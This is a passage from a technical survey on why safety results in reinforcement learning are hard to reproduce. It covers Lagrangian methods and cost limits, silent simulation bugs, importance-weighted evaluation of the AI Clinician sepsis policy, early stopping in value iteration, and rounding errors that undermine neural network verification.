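CPO did better than a Lagrangian method in Yun and colleagues' lane-keeping test, which required the vehicle to stay in the safe region at every step instead of limiting its average cost. Overall, the results are more consistent with CPO working on only some kinds of task than with the original finding being false. They do not support ranking CPO above or below Lagrangian methods in general.

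Some newer comparisons omit CPO. For example, *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) compares its new method with five published ones, including two standard Lagrangian methods.

### How the cost limit can decide the winner

The Safety Gym and OmniSafe comparisons both used a single limit of 25. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues examined the effect of changing the limit in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised 2026). They did 2,480 training runs on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with ten runs for each combination of task and setting.

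They compared two ways of updating the multiplier λ. If ξ is the amount by which measured cost exceeds the limit, gradient ascent uses

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,\xi_k)$$

where η is a step size. The alternative is a controller of the kind engineers use in thermostats, which responds to the current excess and to the accumulated excess I:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max(0,\;K_P\,\xi_k+K_I\,I_k)$$

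The full controller has a third term for how fast cost is rising, but Spoor and colleagues set its weight to zero. The table shows which update had the higher mean return, counting only updates whose mean cost was within the limit. The limits were 10 and 25 for the four navigation tasks, and 25 and 400 for the four velocity tasks.

| Task | Lower limit | Higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Gradient ascent | Controller |
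| Goal | Gradient ascent | Neither within limit |
| Button | Gradient ascent | Controller |
| Push | Gradient ascent | Controller |
| Hopper | Gradient ascent | Controller |
| Walker | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent |
| Half-cheetah | Controller | Controller |
| Ant | Controller | Gradient ascent |

The best-performing method changes on five of the eight tasks. A paper that tested only the navigation tasks would recommend gradient ascent if it used a limit of 10, and the controller if it used a limit of 25.

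Some of these reversals would not recur in another set of runs. On Hopper with the higher limit, the controller's return was 1,713 and gradient ascent's was 1,683, a difference of less than half a standard error. On Button with a limit of 25, gradient ascent had a slightly higher return but ranked below the controller because its mean cost was 26.7, while the controller's was 24.9, just within the limit. The firmest result is that the controller could not enforce the limit of 10 on two tasks. Its cost was 27.5 on Goal and 15.6 on Button, both several standard errors above the limit. Spoor and colleagues tried only one group of controller settings and acknowledge that others might behave differently.

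Spoor and colleagues also trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers per task, from 0.1 to 10, to map the highest return achievable at each cost. On Circle, return rises steeply with cost up to about 20 and only slightly after that. On Hopper, it rises steeply up to 25, more slowly up to about 300, and steeply again beyond that. The same limit can therefore be strict on one task and lenient on another. They recommend testing at two or three limits per task, such as 15 and 40 for Goal.

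Fixing the multiplier did not reliably reproduce a given cost either. On Circle, the multiplier they selected for a limit of 25 gave a mean cost of 4.75, which they attribute to smoothing in the curves they used to select it. On Ant with the lower limit, the selected multiplier gave a mean return of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, so some runs must have failed badly.

### Reimplementing Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

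Multipliers are even harder to transfer between programs. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a reimplementation of Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), a Lagrangian method by Tessler and colleagues. RCPO subtracts the cost times a multiplier λ from the reward at every step. The reimplementers added it to an existing PPO program and trained a two-legged runner with a limit on its average motor torque.

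They report that the runner learned to move forward within the limit, and describe their results as comparable with the original ones. They support this with learning curves, but do not compare the two versions' final reward and torque numerically. Their results with fixed multipliers differ widely from the original ones. In the original paper, a multiplier of 0.1 was enough to reduce the reward to −0.4 and the average torque to 0.14, whereas in the new program a multiplier of 1.0 still allowed a reward of about 1,500 and an average torque of 0.39.

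To compensate, the reimplementers made the multiplier learn faster than the policy, although the original theory assumes it learns more slowly. They suspect that PPO's clipping weakens the effect of the penalty. Their program also updates the networks after a batch of steps that may contain several episodes, while the original updated them after each episode. The experiment is thus a qualitative replication on one task, under conditions the original theory does not cover.

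The published code is also unclear about how the multiplier is updated. A comment gives the correct update, which adds a multiple of the measured torque minus the limit, but the line below it subtracts a variable named after the multiplier instead of the limit. Someone who copied only these lines could not tell what the variable holds. If it holds the limit under a misleading name, the code is correct. If it holds the multiplier, the limit plays no part in the update, and the multiplier drifts towards the average torque.

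### Baselines and how people tune them

Most re-tests of published methods are baseline comparisons in papers that introduce a new method. The new method's developers know it well and have a reason to tune it carefully. Simsir and colleagues, for example, adjusted five settings of their own method separately for each of ten tasks, with the step size of the safety multiplier ranging from 0.002 to 0.12. They did not tune the PPO-based Lagrangian baseline for individual tasks. They also shortened its navigation training to three million steps, compared with ten million for OmniSafe's results, so that all methods had the same amount of experience.

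They did put work into other baselines, and their notes show how sensitive these can be to their settings. One was a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that reuses old experience. On the Goal task, it worked with a policy learning rate of 0.000005, but raising the rate to 0.0003 reduced its return to about zero. Yet they used 0.0003 for the same baseline on the velocity and Circle tasks. A team that used one rate for every task could easily conclude that the method does not work.

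Even standard PPO gives different results in different implementations. OmniSafe lists PPO's return on a swimming task as 113 in its own library, 38 in Tianshou and 274 in Stable-Baselines3. On the half-cheetah task, the figures were 3,507, 6,299 and 5,075, so no library scored highest on both. Safety Gym normalises its scores against PPO's, so the choice of PPO implementation affects those scores too.

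Writing all the methods in one code base removes some of these differences. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* for four published methods and a new one of their own, using six tasks with the same form of cost and the same threshold. The shared code makes the comparison more even, but it can also test a method under conditions it wasn't designed for. Zhang and colleagues constrain the expected future cost in every state and aim for no unsafe steps, while many Lagrangian methods aim for an average cost below a limit. A poor score could reflect the method, a mistake in reimplementing it or the stricter goal.

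Using the inventors' own code does not remove the problem if the test changes. Simsir and colleagues ran the released code of ALGD, a 2026 method by Cheng and colleagues, under conditions quite unlike the original ones:

| Condition | Released ALGD code | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of navigation tasks | Same in every episode | New in every episode |
| Length of navigation episodes | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
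| When the robot reaches the goal | Episode ends | New goal appears |
| Cost limit on navigation tasks | 10 | 25 |
| Test episodes | 1 | 20 |

These changes make the re-test harder in several ways and more useful for judging how widely ALGD works. A weak result would not show that the original figures were wrong, because the robot's task has changed.

The released ALGD code also includes a term in its training objective that the paper does not describe. When Simsir and colleagues removed the term to match the paper, the agent learned nothing useful, so they kept it and disclosed the discrepancy. Researchers who run the released code could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about ALGD from those who implement it from the paper.

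### Faults that do not stop the program

Some faults change a result without causing a crash or error message. Simsir and colleagues found one in their SAC-based baseline. The baseline's cost critic is a network that predicts the discounted future cost of an action. With a cost of 0 or 1 at each step and γ = 0.99, the true value must lie between 0 and 100, but the critic's predictions fell to about −800.

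The policy learns to choose actions with a low predicted cost, so it favours actions for which the critic wrongly predicts a negative cost. The critic's training target includes its own prediction for the next step, which spreads the error back to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a persistent error of −8 per step is enough to produce a predicted cost of −800, because the errors add up to −8 / (1 − 0.99). The policy followed these false predictions, and in this case its return collapsed. Preventing the critic's values from going below zero fixed the problem. Another team could omit this small detail and blame the failure on the Lagrangian method.

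Faults in the simulated environment can affect every method at once, or some methods more than others. Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, audited their own simulation of electric cars looking for charging stations in two Moroccan cities. They found five faults:

- The program counted a car that could not get a charging place once per second instead of once in total. In one set of 55 episodes, it recorded an average of 9,402 rejections per episode, although only 75 cars had set out.
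- The agents and the simulator shared a random number generator. Agents that used more random numbers therefore faced different station breakdowns under the same seed. The breakdown records differed in all 42 pairs of runs that should have matched.
- The program scaled a distance down twice, which shrank one penalty to at most a ten-thousandth of its intended size. This affected the two neural-network agents but not an agent that stored its values in a table.
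- A cap on rewards, which belonged to a later correction, also applied to runs that were supposed to show the uncorrected version.
- The documentation described 17 inputs to the neural networks, but the program supplied 13. Networks trained with 13 and 17 inputs chose different actions in about 16% of 499 recorded situations.

The simulation has no cost limit, but the rejection counter serves as a safety cost because it counts unwanted events. Safety Gym deliberately counts unsafe steps, so a robot that leans against a fragile object for 30 steps has a cost of 30. If another team counts each contact once, the same behaviour has a cost of 1. With a limit of 25, the robot fails under Safety Gym's count and passes under the other team's.

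A fault does not always change a study's conclusion. Moumni and colleagues did 56 more runs to compare separate and shared random number generators. The sequence of breakdowns differed in every matched pair, but they detected no change in the result of an earlier comparison between two reward functions. With only seven seeds per setting, they could have missed a moderate effect. They did not measure how most of the other faults affected final performance. Their audit covers a single project, so it does not estimate how common such faults are.

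After the five faults had been corrected, the team regenerated its results and found five more. In one, the program never released cars that had finished charging, so charging stations stayed at full occupancy in 585 consecutive episode records. Another made a run cover all three periods of the day instead of the intended one.

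## Safety estimates from recorded data, and the sepsis treatment case

A hospital cannot measure an untested treatment policy's death rate by trying it on patients, so researchers use off-policy evaluation to estimate the rate from past patients' records. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Re-analyses of the same kind of patient records since 2018 show that these estimates depend strongly on the analysts' choices.

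### How old records can test a new policy

Some past patients happened to receive the treatments that a new policy would have recommended, and their outcomes are evidence about that policy. To use this evidence, researchers have to correct for how common each course of treatment was. Under a policy π, the probability of one patient's course τ is

$$P_\pi(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

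Here s is the patient's state at step t, a is the treatment, and p describes how the illness develops. Nobody knows p, but it is the same whoever chooses the treatments. It therefore cancels when the probability under the new policy, π₁, is divided by the probability under the clinicians' policy, π₀. For patient i, this leaves the importance weight

$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_1(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_0(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

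A weight of 3 means that this course would be three times as common under the new policy. If G is the patient's return, multiplying by the weight turns an average over the clinicians' patients into an average for the new policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[wG]=\sum_\tau P_{\pi_0}(\tau)\,\frac{P_{\pi_1}(\tau)}{P_{\pi_0}(\tau)}\,G(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[G]$$

This works only if clinicians sometimes gave every treatment the new policy might choose. With n patients, there are two common estimators:

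$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_iG_i,\qquad \hat V_{\mathrm{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Ordinary importance sampling is unbiased, but its estimates can vary widely. Weighted importance sampling is biased in small samples, but its estimate always lies between the lowest and highest observed returns. Replacing the return with the episodic cost gives an estimate of expected cost.

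The effective sample size shows how many patients the estimate really depends on:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals n if all weights are equal, and 1 if a single patient has all the weight.

Suppose 1,000 patients each needed five decisions with two options, and clinicians independently made the new policy's choice half the time. The chance that a patient's clinicians matched the policy on all five decisions is 1/32, so about 31 patients match. Each has a weight of 2⁵, or 32, and everyone else has a weight of zero. The effective sample size is (31 × 32)² / (31 × 32²), or 31. If six of these patients died, the estimated mortality is 19%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 9% to 36%. With ten decisions per patient, about one of the 1,000 patients would match.

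### How the AI Clinician was built and tested

Sepsis is a severe infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis*, published in *Nature Medicine*, used reinforcement learning to choose them:

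1. They took 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, and recorded 48 variables for each patient in four-hour steps, for up to 72 hours.
2. They used 80% of the admissions for training. A clustering program grouped similar measurements into 750 patient states.
3. They divided the dose of each drug into five levels, which gives 25 possible treatments.
4. They counted how often each treatment led from one state to another, and excluded transitions seen fewer than five times.
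5. They set a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99, and calculated the policy with the highest expected return.
6. They built 500 models in this way from different random selections of patients. They kept the one whose policy had the highest 95% lower bound on the remaining 20% of admissions.
7. They tested this policy on 79,073 admissions from a second database, eRI, which covers many American hospitals. Its records did not include 90-day survival, so they used death in hospital.

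If a policy always recommends a single treatment in a given situation, any patient whose doctor departed from it even once gets zero weight in the estimate. Komorowski and colleagues therefore assumed that the AI policy follows its own recommendation 99% of the time. If the other 24 treatments share the remaining 1% equally, a single disagreement still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal.

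On the second database, the AI policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. Mortality was lowest among patients who received doses close to the policy's recommendations.

The AI policy's reported value of 84.5 is doubtful because it implies that almost every patient would survive. Hospital mortality in the second database was 16.4%, which gives an average reward of 67.2. A full 72-hour record has 18 steps, and discounting over 17 of them multiplies the reward by 0.843, giving 56.6, almost exactly the clinicians' reported value. If every patient survived, the same calculation would give 84.3, slightly below the AI policy's value. Shorter stays are discounted less, but even with 14 steps the AI policy's implied mortality is only about 2%. It is more likely that a few survivors had most of the weight in the estimate than that better dosing would prevent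 nearly all deaths. Testing on a second database guards against choosing one of 500 models that scored well by chance, but it does not correct this uneven weighting.

### New patients, shorter steps and the released code

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, wrote their own code because they asked for the original in October 2018 and received a link only in February 2019. They changed the cohort to 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both drugs, 40% of whom died, and the time step to one hour. The clinicians' value fell to between 15 and 20 because these patients were sicker, and the best AI policy scored about 40. Its lead of 20 to 25 points is close to the original lead of 27.6.

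They objected mainly to the method of evaluation. For one patient, their version of the AI recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They also pointed out that in the original study, a policy of never giving either drug usually scored higher than the clinicians.

The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They reasonably objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a fraction of the patients and a different model, so their results could not show whether the original was reproducible. They attributed the no-drug policy's high score to the estimator, which, when scoring that policy, discards everyone who received a drug and so keeps the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI policy could not benefit in this way because it recommends vasopressors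 more often than clinicians gave them. That rules out a bias towards untreated patients, but the treated patients whose care matched the AI policy could still have been unusually healthy.

The reply also defends the model of how patients' conditions change. In 2.5 million simulated stays under the clinicians' policy, predicted mortality was 22.47%, compared with an actual 22.5%. This comparison checks the model on treatments that doctors often gave, but it provides little evidence about the rarer treatments where the AI policy differs. The developers accepted that four-hour steps are coarse and described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

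Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, ran the released code on the same version of MIMIC-III but got a cohort of 20,090 admissions instead of 17,083. The original paper describes data from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, but the code used data from 28 hours before to 52 hours after. The code also used 47 variables instead of 48.

They then examined individual recommendations. One patient state appeared 632 times in the training data. Clinicians most often gave patients in this state 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, while the AI policy recommended 848 ml and a substantial vasopressor dose, a treatment clinicians had chosen only six times. One of these patients was recovering well from heart surgery. In some of the model's simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, although clinicians would first reduce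 the drug gradually and monitor her.

### How the state grouping and the estimator change the result

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) studied these problems in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* before the AI Clinician paper appeared. Their team included three of that paper's five authors and trained its own policies on data from 19,275 patients in MIMIC-III.

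They first grouped the measurements into 100 states, then repeated the grouping from four other random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement with the first policy was 14%. Komorowski and colleagues also tested the effect of grouping by keeping the AI policy fixed and estimating the clinicians' policy from 500 different groupings. The AI policy's lower bound was above the clinicians' upper bound in only 66.4% of these groupings.

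Gottesman and colleagues next kept 750 states and changed the estimator, using 50 random divisions of the data. The clinicians' value was about 30. The results for the learned policy depended on the method:

- A model-based estimate gave about 70. With their discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 steps, even zero mortality would give only about 50.
- Unweighted importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100.
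- A weighted doubly robust estimator, which combines importance weights with a model, put the learned policy ahead of the clinicians.
- A weighted estimator without the model showed no clear lead, and never treating anyone scored best.

Much of this instability comes from the weights. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had nonzero weight under the learned policy. These patients were also unrepresentative, with stays averaging 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

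The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern for policies that recommended random doses or no treatment. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to agree with doctors' most successful decisions.

### Other rewards and time steps

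*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) added a reward for short-term improvement in a patient's condition, which moved the policy's recommendations closer to what clinicians did. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) varied the treatment history, time step, reward, network and random seed of another sepsis model. Some of these changes had large effects with no clear physiological explanation.

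*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) is the most careful test of the time step. It uses the same 18,377 hospital stays throughout and sets the reward to 100 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting in the evaluation. A policy's value is therefore the estimated percentage of patients who survive, which was 94.1% for the clinicians. The table shows one of the paper's two types of policy, tested on data with the same time step as in training. The last column uses fitted-Q evaluation, which trains a model to predict the outcome under the new policy.

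| Time step | Survival by importance weighting (95% interval) | Effective sample size | Survival by fitted-Q evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% (93.5 to 97.9) | 48 | 94.4% |
| 2 hours | 95.2% (92.6 to 97.1) | 81 | 95.4% |
| 4 hours | 94.9% (92.5 to 96.7) | 162 | 95.3% |
| 8 hours | 94.1% (92.0 to 95.7) | 306 | 96.7% |

The policy with one-hour steps has the highest estimated survival by importance weighting and the lowest by fitted-Q evaluation. All four importance-weighting intervals include the clinicians' 94.1%, so these estimates do not show an improvement over the clinicians. Three of the four fitted-Q estimates lie outside their own published 95% intervals, so the fitted-Q results need checking.

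Shorter time steps mean more decisions per patient and more chances for the policy to disagree with the recorded treatment, which reduces the effective sample size. When Sun and Tang compared candidate policies, estimated survival was close to 100% where the effective sample size was small, and fell as the effective sample size grew. The AI Clinician's nearly perfect score fits this pattern.

Small effective samples remain a problem. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), one neural-network policy had an effective sample size of 1.0 out of 500 patients because a single patient had almost all the weight. Weighted importance sampling is still in use. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) applied it to 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the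 database. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) points out that sepsis studies have consistently reused the same data and problem definition. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies of different patients.

### A lower bound instead of an estimate

In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced high-confidence off-policy evaluation, which calculates a value that the new policy will meet or exceed with, say, 95% confidence. Their method limits the influence of very large weights. A simpler version shows how this works. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, choose a threshold c, and let Y be the smaller of wG and c for each patient. Because returns are never negative, capping them can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value V.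 With the inequality given in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020), the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$V\ \ge\ \bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Here Ȳ is the average of Y and S² is its sample variance. In the earlier example, 25 of the 31 matching patients survived. With a return of 1 for survival and c = 32, Ȳ is 0.80. The two deductions are 0.43 and 0.28, so the 95% lower bound on survival is about 9%. With 100,000 patients and the same proportions, the bound would be 75%.

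The bound depends on several assumptions, which a paper must state:

- Patients' records are independent of one another.
- Returns have known lower and upper limits.
- The researchers fixed the threshold and the policy without looking at the data used for the bound.
- They know the probability with which clinicians chose each treatment.
- The recorded state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.
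- Future patients resemble those in the records.

*High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) restates the original theorem, including its requirements of independence and fixed thresholds. In medicine, the clinicians' probabilities are usually the least reliable part of the calculation, because researchers have to estimate them. If each estimate is 20% too low, each decision inflates the weight by a factor of 1.25, so the weight of a patient with 18 decisions is about 56 times its correct value.

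A safety claim also needs an upper bound on cost, and capping large costs would make a policy look safer than it is. Researchers can avoid this underestimate by defining the return as the maximum possible cost minus the actual cost. A lower bound on the expected return then gives an upper bound on the expected cost.

Exact bounds need a lot of data. According to *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020), a tight bound from the 2015 method can take ten million recorded episodes. The AI Clinician's two databases together had about 96,000 admissions. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) describe the bootstrap as a more data-efficient alternative, but its bounds are only approximate. Komorowski and colleagues used the bootstrap and acknowledged that its intervals may be biased. If nearly all the weight belongs to a few survivors, most resamples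 will contain almost no weighted deaths, which will make the interval narrow even if the estimate is inaccurate.

### What a clinical paper should report

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, suggest that readers ask whether the program had every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions, how large the effective sample was, and whether the policy would behave as intended with new patients. The sepsis studies suggest what else others need to reproduce an estimate:

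- **Patients:** the identifiers of everyone included, the code that selected them, and the treatment of missing values. Komorowski and colleagues did publish lists of identifiers.
- **Problem definition:** the time step, the period covered, the dose levels, the outcome, the reward and the discount factor.
- **States:** the variables, the grouping method, its random seed and the results with other seeds.
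- **Estimator:** its exact formula, how the authors estimated the clinicians' probabilities, and any softening of the policy or capping of weights.
- **Weights:** the effective sample size and its definition, the largest weight, and how the patients with most of the weight differ from the rest. Gottesman and colleagues counted patients with non-zero weight, while Sun and Tang used the formula above, which can give a much smaller number.
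- **Comparisons:** the number of models tried, the rule for choosing one, and the scores of random treatment and no treatment under the same estimator.

Gottesman and colleagues also advise researchers to evaluate policies that stay close to what doctors already do, because the records contain more evidence about those policies.

### Why patient records cannot settle whether a policy is safe

Re-analysis can show that an estimate depends on a few patients, changes with an arbitrary choice of grouping, or comes from a method that also favours withholding treatment. In the sepsis case, it has removed most of the support for the claimed benefit, but it has not shown that the AI policy would harm patients, because the records contain too few courses of treatment that resemble the policy's recommendations.

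More records would not correct for missing variables. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill in a way that doctors notice but do not record. Treatment reduces mortality from 50% to 40% among these patients and from 10% to 5% among the others. Doctors treat 90% of the severely ill patients and 10% of the others. In the records, 36.5% of treated patients died, compared with 14% of untreated ones. Importance weighting would therefore estimate mortality at 14% if no one were treated, when the true figure is 30%. Treating everyone would reduce mortality to 22.5%. The effective sample size would not reveal the error, because half of the patients were untreated and so match the no-treatment policy.

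No statistical test can prove that the records include every such variable. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, calls the assumption that nothing important is missing "rarely true".

Other checks can detect particular dangers without estimating a policy's overall value. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, assessed the AI Clinician against four defined clinical hazards. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes changing a patient's measurements in controlled ways and checking whether the recommendations still follow treatment guidelines. A policy that fails such a check needs correcting before use, but passing does not show how many patients would survive. Komorowski and colleagues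 wrote in the original paper that their system would need prospective evaluation in clinical trials.

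## Errors in exact and verified safety calculations

Safety figures that a program computes from a complete model have no sampling error, and neither do proofs that a neural network gives no forbidden output for any input in a given range. Both can still be wrong because the program stopped too soon, rounded its numbers or used a formula with a faulty proof.

### How value iteration can stop too early

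A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, is a program that calculates probabilities from a model. Under a fixed policy, the robot moves from state s to state s′ with a known probability P(s, s′). Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. Then x(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if the task has ended safely. Otherwise, x(s) is the average of x(s′) over the possible next states, weighted by P(s, s′).

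Value iteration finds these probabilities by repetition. The program sets x to 1 in unsafe states and 0 in all others, then recalculates every other value from the previous round:

$$x_{k+1}(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,x_k(s')$$

After k rounds, the value is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps. It never falls and approaches the true probability from below. If the policy is not fixed, the program takes the highest or lowest value over the available actions in each round, which gives the worst or best result any policy could have.

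Value iteration usually stops when no value changes by more than a small threshold from one iteration to the next. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) gives 10⁻⁶ as the default threshold in most model checkers and points out that it has no general relation to the error in the result.

For example, suppose that at each step a robot stays in its current state with probability 0.999, fails with probability 0.0005 and finishes safely with probability 0.0005. Failing and finishing are equally likely, so the true failure probability is 0.5. Value iteration calculates

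$$x_{k+1}=0.0005+0.999\,x_k,\qquad x_0=0$$

The first round gives 0.0005. This change is below the threshold of 0.001, so the calculation stops and the program reports a failure probability of 0.05% instead of the correct 50%.

After k rounds, the value is 0.5 × (1 − 0.999ᵏ), so the error is 0.5 × 0.999ᵏ. The last change was 0.0005 × 0.999ᵏ⁻¹, so the error is always 999 times the last change. With the default threshold of 10⁻⁶, the program would stop after about 6,200 rounds at 0.499, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But if the robot stayed put with probability 0.999999 and the rest were again split equally, the program would stop after one round, at 0.0000005, even with the default threshold.

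Some programs divide the change by the new value before comparing it with the threshold. This prevents the immediate stop, but in the original example a relative threshold of 0.001 still ends the calculation at about 0.25, half the true value. Discounting makes the problem manageable because, with a discount factor γ, the error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the last iteration, or 99 times that change for γ = 0.99. Without discounting, the multiplier depends on how slowly the system approaches an end state, which is hard to determine in a model with millions of states.

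The reported 0.0005 would be correct as the probability of failure within one step. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the probability is 31.6%, and with no time limit it is 50%. Two teams could therefore correctly calculate different figures from the same model if their papers did not specify the time limit.

### Calculating an upper bound as well

The same early stop would also put the robot's chance of finishing safely at 0.0005. The two probabilities should add up to 1 but add up to only 0.001, so the calculation is far from finished. The failure probability could be anywhere between 0.0005 and 0.9995.

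Interval iteration, introduced by Haddad and Monmege, makes this kind of check systematic. The program runs value iteration twice, once from 0 and once from 1. The true probability always lies between the two results. The program stops when they are close enough and reports the midpoint. In the example, the gap after k rounds is 0.999ᵏ, so guaranteeing an error below 0.001 takes about 6,200 rounds instead of one.

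When the program calculates an upper bound on the highest failure probability, it can get stuck if the model lets the robot move back and forth between two states forever. Both states can keep their starting value of 1 because each takes its value from the other. The program must first merge such loops into single states, which takes extra memory. Expected costs are harder to bound because, unlike probabilities, they have no obvious upper limit to start from. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) presents a method that derives upper bounds during the calculation.

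Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration guesses the upper bound and then tests it:

1. Run ordinary value iteration until it stops.
2. Add the permitted error to each value to get a candidate upper bound.
3. Apply another round to the candidate. If no value rises, the candidate is a valid upper bound.
4. If the test fails, continue the ordinary iteration with a smaller threshold and try again.

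In the example, the first candidate is 0.0005 + 0.001 = 0.0015. Another round raises it to about 0.0020, so the program rejects it. Each round raises any candidate below 0.5 and lowers any candidate above 0.5. The program therefore cannot accept a bound until the lower value has passed 0.499. Unlike interval iteration with merged loops, this method may never finish on some models, although it finished on every model that Hartmanns and Kaminski tried.

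The comparison covered 94 calculations from a public collection of models, half of them probabilities and half expected rewards. Where a reference answer was available, only ordinary value iteration gave wrong results. Most of its answers were accurate, but it was wrong more often for expected rewards than for probabilities. The optimistic method usually took less than 50% longer than ordinary value iteration, and many of the models on which it took much longer were ones that ordinary value iteration got wrong. One of the difficult models was designed to expose the stopping error, but others were not.

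According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), nobody knew a reliable stopping rule for these probabilities until a few years earlier, and all model checkers used rules without guarantees. Several still used such rules by default in 2019. Simulation can catch the largest errors. For example, if a program reports a failure probability of 0.05% but about half of 100 simulated runs fail, the calculation is wrong. Simulation is much less useful for checking whether a reported probability of one in a million should be one in a hundred thousand.

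### Proofs about neural networks and rounding

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given range. For the robot, the property might be that the network never chooses "forwards" when its sensors show a hazard zone directly ahead. The verifier looks for the smallest margin by which the correct output beats the others. If this margin is above zero, the property holds. Otherwise, the input that produces it is a counterexample.

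Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the rounding that can make two training runs diverge also affects the verifier and the network. If the verifier computes a smallest margin of 0.0000001 but rounding can change the network's outputs by 0.000001, the real network may violate a property that the verifier has certified.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a verifier's guarantee when a network runs on ordinary software. They trained two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small photographs. A verifier called MIPVerify certified that small changes to certain images could not alter the classification. Jia and Rinard then ran the networks with five standard methods of calculating a network's layers, searched for counterexamples, and found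 them in 82 of 320 cases.

The number of cases with counterexamples depended on the method of calculation. The method with the largest rounding errors, a fast algorithm for graphics processors, produced counterexamples in 32 of its 64 cases. The other four methods each produced them in between 8 and 18 cases. A certificate can therefore be false for one installation of a network even if nobody can find a counterexample for another installation with identical weights.

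These figures do not estimate how often certificates are false in normal use, because Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier could only just certify it. They also tested CROWN, a verifier that uses looser bounds and so fails to prove some true properties. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the adjusted ones, so its looser bounds prevented false certificates in this test. However, it did certify a false property of a network they built for that purpose.

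Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger range of inputs than the paper claims guarantees nothing, since the rounding error may exceed the extra margin. One sounder approach they discuss is for the verifier to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but the result then applies only to specified methods of running the network. Another is for developers to restrict the network to coarsely spaced numbers, so that rounding removes any differences between implementations.

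In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. All the verifiers they tested were still vulnerable, including methods whose bounds on the exact output are provably correct. Such networks are a threat mainly when they come from an untrusted supplier, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce them.

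### What verification competitions can detect

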